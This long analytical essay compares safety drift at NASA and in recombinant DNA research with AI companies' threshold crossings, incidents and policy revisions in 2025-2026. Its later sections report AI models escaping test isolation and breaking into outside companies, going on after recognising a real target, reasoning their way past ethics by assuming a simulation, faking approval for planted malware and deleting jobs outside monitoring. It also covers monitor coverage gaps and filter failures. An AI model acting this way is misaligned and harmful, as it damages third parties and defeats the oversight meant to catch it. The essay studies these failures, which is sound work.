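At each step, reviewers compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none. The official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that people in the program thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had. The limit of 0.090 inches left a margin of only about 5 percent, and the damage in April 1985 was almost twice that limit. Managers blamed the leak test. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the damage should have cast doubt on the same calculation for the other joints.

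The leak test was part of the problem. Technicians blew air into each joint to check the seal, and the air made holes in the putty that could later let hot gas reach the rings. As they raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure made more holes, but they wanted to be sure each ring had sealed.

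Warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall mentioned that low temperature made leaks more likely. By the time the analysis reached NASA headquarters, it was a single page that did not mention temperature. In laboratory tests that spring, a compressed ring sprang back at once at 100°F, but at 50°F it had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. In December an engineer at Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although his own team was still looking for a solution. He told the Commission that he did so because he had been asked to.

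On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched with its joints at 31°F. In the discussion, people had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no obvious pattern. Including flights without damage would have revealed one. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300.

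### What a safe flight proved

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to NASA treating past flights as proof of safety. The rings weren't designed to erode, so erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint. The damage varied from flight to flight for unknown reasons, so it could be worse on the next one. Feynman compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second.

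NASA officials had claimed a "safety factor of three", because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman replied with the example of a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was meant to carry, the design has failed and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing.

Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight at roughly one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The first 24 flights all returned safely, which had a 79 percent chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. The safe returns therefore favored the managers' estimate by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. The eroded O-rings were much stronger evidence, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

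Feynman found similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule was to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. For one set of turbine blades, the limit became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. Some people then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke, and no blade had broken.

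### Rule-breakers or rule-followers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the Challenger disaster. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke rules. After going through the records in the National Archives, she concluded that the managers had followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe.

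In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains how sincere people could misread so many warnings. An undamaged flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. The worst damage occurred in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur, such as record cold in Florida. Minor damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. NASA also depended on Congress for money and had a schedule to keep, so it stopped flights for problems that clearly threatened a shuttle but not for ambiguous ones. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious a problem was, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

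Vaughan's account has weaknesses. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the rings, but the chief of the astronaut office called them "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer told the Rogers Commission that he would have insisted on a new design in 1982 if he had known. Some engineers also didn't come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. That October a colleague began a report with the word "HELP!" By then, the managers' failure to act on their engineers' warnings was a bigger problem than their own failure to see the danger.

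The board that investigated NASA's second shuttle disaster sided with Vaughan against Feynman. It argued that the comparison to Russian roulette is possible only in hindsight, because NASA's staff did not think they were gambling with lives. But according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that makes this argument, so it is not independent support for her theory. The argument also does not answer Feynman's main point, that a safe flight with a damaged ring was poor evidence that the next one would be safe, whatever the managers believed.

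### Foam, and what NASA forgot

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. Insulating foam had fallen from its fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a familiar pattern of accepting a known hazard. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Even a thumbnail could mark the shuttle's heat-protection tiles, and debris damaged more than 300 of them on the first flight. As shuttles kept landing safely, NASA began to treat foam as a maintenance problem and filed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience.

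Three months before Columbia's last launch, a large piece of foam struck a booster on another flight. Specialists recommended that NASA list the strike as a formal anomaly, which would have required the agency to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before flying again. Managers declined, and the deadline for an explanation slipped past the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. According to a slide in favor of flying, foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same place again. The accident investigation board later found that foam had come off there on about 10 percent of flights with usable pictures.

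NASA had also forgotten an earlier near miss. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The shuttle might have burned through on reentry if a thick aluminum plate hadn't happened to lie under the missing tile. Mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera. In 2003 managers declined to have Columbia's crew look for damage or to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit.

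Everyone at NASA remembered Challenger, but that did not keep the reforms in place. The Rogers Commission had called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all the agency's safety staff. NASA set up an office without that authority, and Vaughan reports that local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff, and each successful mission made the cuts look more reasonable. Even the term "in-family" came from a post-Challenger reform, which was meant to direct attention to unfamiliar problems but also drew it away from familiar ones. Many at NASA believed the agency had changed too much for Columbia to have anything in common with Challenger.

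### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s they mostly used *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

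No one had been hurt and no experiment had gone wrong, but the scientists wanted time to work out how large the risk was. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed careful procedures, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. They also set levels of biological containment. Researchers could use K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, for the lowest-risk work, but riskier work required a weakened version of which no more than one in 100 million bacteria were expected to survive outside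 the laboratory. Copying random pieces of mouse DNA required a P3 laboratory and the weakened bacteria. NIH banned some experiments, including the release of altered organisms into the environment.

### What NIH relaxed, and on what evidence

The guidelines were less than three years old when their first major revision took effect in January 1979. Any cancers caused by escaped bacteria might not have appeared yet, so the lack of reported harm was weak evidence of safety. NIH had better evidence from studies that examined the danger directly.

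British researchers had tested whether K-12 could live in people by having volunteers swallow it, and it usually disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA would not make K-12 able to cause an epidemic. That same year, biologists discovered that animal genes usually contain long stretches that a cell must cut out before it can use them. Bacteria can't make these cuts, so they were unlikely to make a working animal protein by accident.

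A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH ran the most direct test by deliberately making something close to what people feared. Under maximum containment, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. Mice are very easy to infect with polyoma, but these did not become infected. Some forms of the viral DNA could cause infection when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself. The team published its results in 1979.

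NIH relaxed the rules in stages. By 1980 researchers could do most experiments with K-12 in a P1 laboratory without using the weakened bacteria, and NIH soon stopped reviewing most of these experiments in advance. In 1982 it replaced its remaining bans with requirements for review. It considered making the guidelines voluntary but decided against it.

Researchers still needed NIH approval to copy genes for the most potent toxins, to release altered organisms, or to give a microbe resistance to a drug if this could make a disease harder to treat. Local committees that included outsiders still oversaw work at each institution. The exemption for K-12 did not cover DNA from dangerous pathogens or cultures larger than ten liters. A researcher who moved from a familiar experiment to a restricted one therefore lost the benefit of the relaxed rules.

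### Sound learning, or pressure and luck

Many of the scientists involved think this was how precaution should work. They stopped before anyone was hurt, studied the danger and loosened the rules as the evidence came in. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg noted that researchers had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake.

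The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), gives much more weight to commercial and political pressure. The first genetic engineering companies were forming, and biologists in the United States feared falling behind those in Europe. Congress was considering laws that many scientists opposed, and reassuring evidence helped their case. Critics also pointed out that the Falmouth meeting had concentrated on epidemics. It did less to settle whether K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or harm a few laboratory workers.

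NIH was also somewhat lucky. It tested one virus in one species of bacterium but relaxed its rules for a much wider range of experiments. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had unexpectedly enabled it to kill even some vaccinated mice. The reassuring results for K-12 provided very little evidence about what genetic engineering could do to a virus that was already dangerous.

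The pressure was real, but it doesn't make the evidence on K-12 wrong. If a mouse stays healthy after eating the bacteria, that is evidence about their safety even if the experimenter hopes to found a company. The case for relaxing the rules was strong for K-12 and weaker for organisms less like the ones NIH had tested.

### What separated the two

NASA and NIH both relaxed their standards under pressure, and both could point to an absence of disasters. But NASA kept finding more damaged parts, including eroded O-rings, while NIH had seen no sign that its experiments were behaving unexpectedly. If an AI company relaxes a safeguard after a year without incidents, it matters whether its models also behaved as expected that year. A model that repeatedly got around its restrictions without doing harm would be more like NASA's eroded O-rings than NIH's uneventful experiments.

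NIH also ran new tests of the hazard. Researchers did the polyoma experiment under maximum containment, so it could safely have produced a bad result. NASA's main tests measured how much damage an O-ring could survive, not what was causing the damage. Its contractor did test the effect of cold, but the alarming result did not change the decision to fly. Flights carrying astronauts also served as tests.

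Independent review also made a difference within NASA. Feynman praised the shuttle's flight software group, where a separate team tested each new version as a customer would and treated any error as serious, even though the test had harmed nobody. Managers had suggested cutting the tests because the record was so good, but he saw no sign that standards had gradually slipped there, as they had with the boosters and engines. By contrast, according to the Rogers Commission, no one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before Challenger's launch. NIH was less independent than the software testers because it both paid for the research and regulated it. But it published proposed changes for comment, and its advisory committee came to include people from outside biology.

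Finally, NIH's rules listed the organisms, genes and quantities that would bring back stricter review. But they did not list results that would automatically restore the old rules for K-12, so they are only a partial model for a backup trigger. NASA's launch constraint looked stronger on paper, since it was supposed to stop flights until someone had solved the problem, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it, and he did so six times in a row. An AI company's trigger would have the same weakness if the people who want to release a model could decide that it didn't apply.

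### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions that led to the Challenger disaster now exist at AI companies. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

The first is production pressure. At NASA, it forced engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in the race among AI companies and between the United States and China. Another is false assurance from prior success. When a company releases a model without incident, it may take this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which is too strong, since a release without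 incident is still weak evidence of safety.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure can keep information from people who need it. At Three Mile Island, operators handled small faults with informal workarounds that they did not report, so people who could have acted on the pattern never saw it. An AI company's safety researchers may likewise find problems that don't reach or influence the people who decide on a release. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who resigned and complained publicly, and they may not be typical.

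The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and AI companies also write, run and enforce most of their own tests. AI never had strong outside oversight, so "erosion" may be the wrong word for it, but a company that judges its own thresholds can change them without persuading anyone else.

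Barkett and colleagues admit that their argument is conceptual and that "consistency is not proof", so they propose judging policy revisions by what prompts them. They note that AI researchers are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was. They also acknowledge that engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning.

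Others have applied Vaughan's idea to more ordinary AI risks. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Rehberger argues that companies let models act on text that could contain such instructions with less and less human oversight because this usually goes well, and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

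### Cases that ended in disaster

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which rarely happens without a disaster. The cases therefore show how standards slipped before a disaster but, as Barkett and colleagues accept, not how often standards slip without one. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered. If the process is that common, finding it at a company is weaker evidence that a disaster is coming.

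Suppose that 1 percent of risky projects end in disaster, and standards slipped beforehand in 90 percent of those. If standards also slip in 60 percent of the projects that end safely, learning that a project's standards have slipped raises the chance of disaster only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent. If they slip in just 5 percent of safe projects, it raises the chance to about 15 percent. Studying disasters can show how often standards slipped before them, but the conclusion depends mostly on how often standards slip in projects that end safely, which nobody has measured for AI companies.

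Hindsight also makes a disaster look inevitable. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* complained that people who had once treated the shuttle as perfect now talked as if Challenger had been bound to fail. Vaughan notes that the Columbia disaster likewise drew attention away from any accidents that NASA's post-Challenger reforms had prevented. Hindsight has the opposite effect on views of recombinant DNA, which people cite as a model of caution partly because it ended well.

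A fairer sample would include every known problem that an organization accepted, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. AI companies could start such a sample by logging each exception to their safety policies and the reason for it. Looking only at disasters repeats the mistake people made the night before Challenger's launch, when they compared the temperatures of the flights with damage and left out the flights without it.

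## The incident record after AI models crossed their thresholds

AI companies' disclosures since May 2025 show much of what followed each threshold crossing, although the companies do not publish a log of the exceptions they make to their safety policies. Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that one of their models made possible. But in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers during a test, and other developers then found similar incidents of their own.

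### Crossings since May 2025

The table lists the main crossings, including possible ones that the developer could not confirm. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for the stricter safeguards it introduced for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Status | Harm reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Chemical and biological weapons (ASL-3) | Not ruled out | No attack, but filters were off for some users for eleven months |
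| June 2025 | OpenAI, models then in development | Biology, "High" | Approaching | No attack |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Confirmed | No attack |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Judged not crossed | No attack |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack, "High" | Confirmed | The model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face |
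| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyberattack, "Critical" | Not ruled out | None linked to Astra when OpenAI announced this |

Anthropic adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 without being sure the model had reached the threshold, as gentic.news points out. A year later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached its threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and added safeguards for both.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattack covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of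 Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, it also told the White House that it would delay the release.

Anthropic's models are missing from the cyberattack rows because, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is notes, the company's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic nevertheless kept Mythos 5 from general release because of its hacking ability, and sold the same model, with stronger filters, under the name Fable 5.

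### Attempted misuse in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the best public evidence of attempted misuse. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before. It had found the activity or banned the users in at least four of the cases by May, so for several months the lack of public reports did not mean that nothing had happened.

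In one case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

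Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to its weakest ones, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. The filters let most of that work through because they are designed to stop novices from making known weapons.

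None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The users in the five cases were trained scientists, so the cases also provide little evidence about novices, who were the main concern in 2025.

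The cases suggest that safeguards partly explain the lack of biological incidents. Safeguards blocked one project's requests and kept another from using the most capable models. But if a blocked researcher switches to a rival's model, the filter improves one company's record without making the world much safer.

Limited capability probably explains more of the absence of attacks in 2025. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can't give the same assurance about current models, and reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts at some highly complex biological tasks. The lack of attacks in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

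### Eleven months without filters

For most of the first year after the ASL-3 crossing, Anthropic's biological filters were not running for about 50,000 people. The company disclosed this in its *Risk Report* in August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a detailed account.

The 50,000 were contractors who used Claude on platforms that collect human feedback for training. A setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters there, along with the log of requests that the filters would have flagged. The fault lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. In that time the contractors generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

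The Next Web does not say what led Anthropic to find the fault. Ordinary review could not have revealed any misuse, because the flagged requests never reached a reviewer.

Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure that short conversations are safe, since an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one answer.

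The search was least thorough for red-teaming conversations, where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have found work with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough for their purposes. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations. All 30 were harmless, but by the rule of three, up to about a tenth of the total, or some 35 conversations, could have been harmful.

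The gap was also an accidental experiment in what people do without filters. If none of the 50,000 sought help with a weapon, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 for the share of similar people who would. That would still allow up to 600 such users in a service with ten million. The contractors presumably didn't know the filters were off, so anyone who expected the filters to work had little reason to try.

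This near miss went unnoticed during a period that looked safe, and if nobody exploited the fault, that was luck. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed real-time filters among the company's safeguards and rated the risk from known weapons as very low, but Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms in it. The company has since raised that rating to low and concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely than it had thought. That inference is sound, and it applies to other companies too.

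### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep them isolated from the internet. The models escaped that isolation and, looking for answers to the test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

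Between July 11 and 13, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI said that its customers' data was not affected, but later found that the incident had reached more outside organizations than the company had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid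 could have had much worse consequences.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw a model using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to one of the cyberattack tests. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 4 the models' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff closed the weaknesses they found, and testing resumed on July 7. The models were back on the internet the next day.

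The managers who handled the July outage did not know how much the models had been communicating. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The decision of June 27 resembles NASA's response to eroded O-rings. In both cases, staff found the system doing something its design did not allow, judged that it could continue, and gave up a chance to prevent the accident.

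An incident can change an estimate much more than a quiet year can. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the four explanations, one quiet year lowers the probability that a capability is dangerous and poorly guarded from 20 to 15 percent, while a year with a reported incident raises it from 20 to 75 percent. The poor guarding behind this break-in was inside OpenAI's testing program. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have identified the activity as unsafe, so the break-in is weaker evidence about what customers could do with the same models.

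### Tests at other organizations

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, six led to unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest of the six runs dated from April.

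In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

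Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. The test instructions falsely stated that the models had no internet access, so the models mostly assumed that real companies were part of the exercise. This plausibly explains much of what happened, but not all of it. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it realized that its target was real. Anthropic calls the pattern encouraging but cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

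The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem days later. Between July 25 and 28 it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, according to ai.rud.is. It gave them internet access on purpose and removed their normal safeguards. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets without anyone directing them to. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst one, a model tried to plant malware in an open-source project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

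Anthropic had stopped all its own cyberattack tests on July 23, two days before the institute's runs began, but that pause and a public warning were not enough to make the institute's tests safe.

The two sets of tests also had very different rates of trouble: six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, in one set, and ten in 122, or about 8 percent, in the other. The rate therefore depends heavily on the task, the instructions and the model's access, so a low rate in one set of tests is poor evidence about the rate in another.

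Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. By September, Anthropic had revealed a fourth incident, according to the headline of a video accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

### Attacks by criminals and spies

People have also deliberately used AI models in attacks, which have done more damage than the tests did. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

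Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents to do nearly all the work in two attacks. In one, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In the other, they breached a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm would have happened without AI, since groups like these stole data long before they had AI. Anthropic argues that, a year earlier, campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators. All the cyberattack cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may explain the lack of cases, but Fable 5 was also available for only about two months of the period.

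In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 it reported that attackers of every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, were using the same approach. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the setup. If attackers run it with an open model, which they can also download, no developer can enforce safeguards on them.

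None of these incidents comes close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But for cyberattack, it is no longer reasonable to say that the capability was less dangerous than feared, because models have repeatedly broken into real companies, sometimes with basic techniques. Safeguards may explain why the strongest released models have a cleaner record. Luck better explains the limited damage from the tests, because the models chose their targets without regard to how much harm a break-in might do. Some harm also went unnoticed for months, so more probably remains undiscovered.

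### Who notices harm, and who must report it

Developers' own monitoring has caught few of these failures early. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion itself and went to the police before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had gained access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which then ran without biological filters for about two weeks. In another incident, an Anthropic agent working outside the monitoring system deleted a large number of other jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone.

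Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents either. When Anthropic reached two of the three organizations that Claude had broken into, neither had noticed the intrusion. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

Anthropic's monitoring at the time makes that complaint credible. Its automated monitor checked only 0.2 percent of the type of internal traffic in which the incidents occurred, according to ai.rud.is. If a break-in took 100 separate exchanges and the monitor sampled each independently, it would have had about an 18 percent chance of checking even one of them. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. It has also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber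 safeguards to follow certain security practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The developer may be the only one able to notice biological misuse before an attack. Anthropic found its five cases by examining conversations that no government or journalist could see. It found some hard to judge because the same request can serve a vaccine program or a weapons program. If a developer keeps no record of conversations, or loses its log as Anthropic did, nobody can notice the misuse before an attack.

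The law requires fairly little reporting. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, obliges frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But most of its definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has led to actual harm. A break-in that injures nobody or a filter that fails for eleven months without any known misuse could fall outside it. Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the government soon after they occur, but that would help only if the definition included near misses.

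Outside registers do not fill the gap, because they can list only incidents that someone has already made public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs one such register, an AI incident monitor that has an entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Much of the record depends on what companies choose to disclose. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, including the filter failure. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that has reported no such failure may have had none or may never have looked, so comparing companies by their published failures tends to penalize the one that searched hardest and disclosed most.

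## How AI companies rewrote their safety policies after the crossings

Companies choose which incidents to disclose, but they publish their safety policies. Anthropic keeps every old version of its policy online, most with a marked-up comparison to the previous one, so anyone can check what changed and when. Barkett and colleagues propose treating such revisions as data. They expect a company that is normalizing deviance to make its procedures more permissive and entrench clauses that adjust to competitors, while they expect a company that is learning to qualify or strengthen its thresholds.

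This test is hard to apply because companies often loosen some rules and tighten others in the same revision. "Qualify" is also ambiguous, since a company that adds detail to a threshold may make it more accurate, harder to reach, or both. The company's stated reason for each change and how close its models were to the threshold at the time help in judging a revision.

### Anthropic's early revisions

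Anthropic began loosening its rules before any of its models had crossed a threshold. Its first policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months, with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the safety margin.

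Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led staff to test often rather than well, and that the science was too immature to support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, but the company was also replacing rules it had failed to keep with easier ones. Version 2.0 did not only loosen the policy, since it also added an AI research threshold.

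Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Those safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states from the threats this security had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by any state.

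Anthropic called the revision minor. It worried mainly that many novices would get an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This is a real argument about risk, but it has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could post them online, letting anyone run the model without filters.

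Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, which looks bad. However, a company about to apply a rule for the first time will study its wording closely, and may find real mistakes. We can't tell from the date alone whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic still described its safety policy in version 2.2 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from the original policy that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

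Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, removed this pledge. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do. It separately recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic says it gave up its pledge to pause because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective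 regulation. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation.

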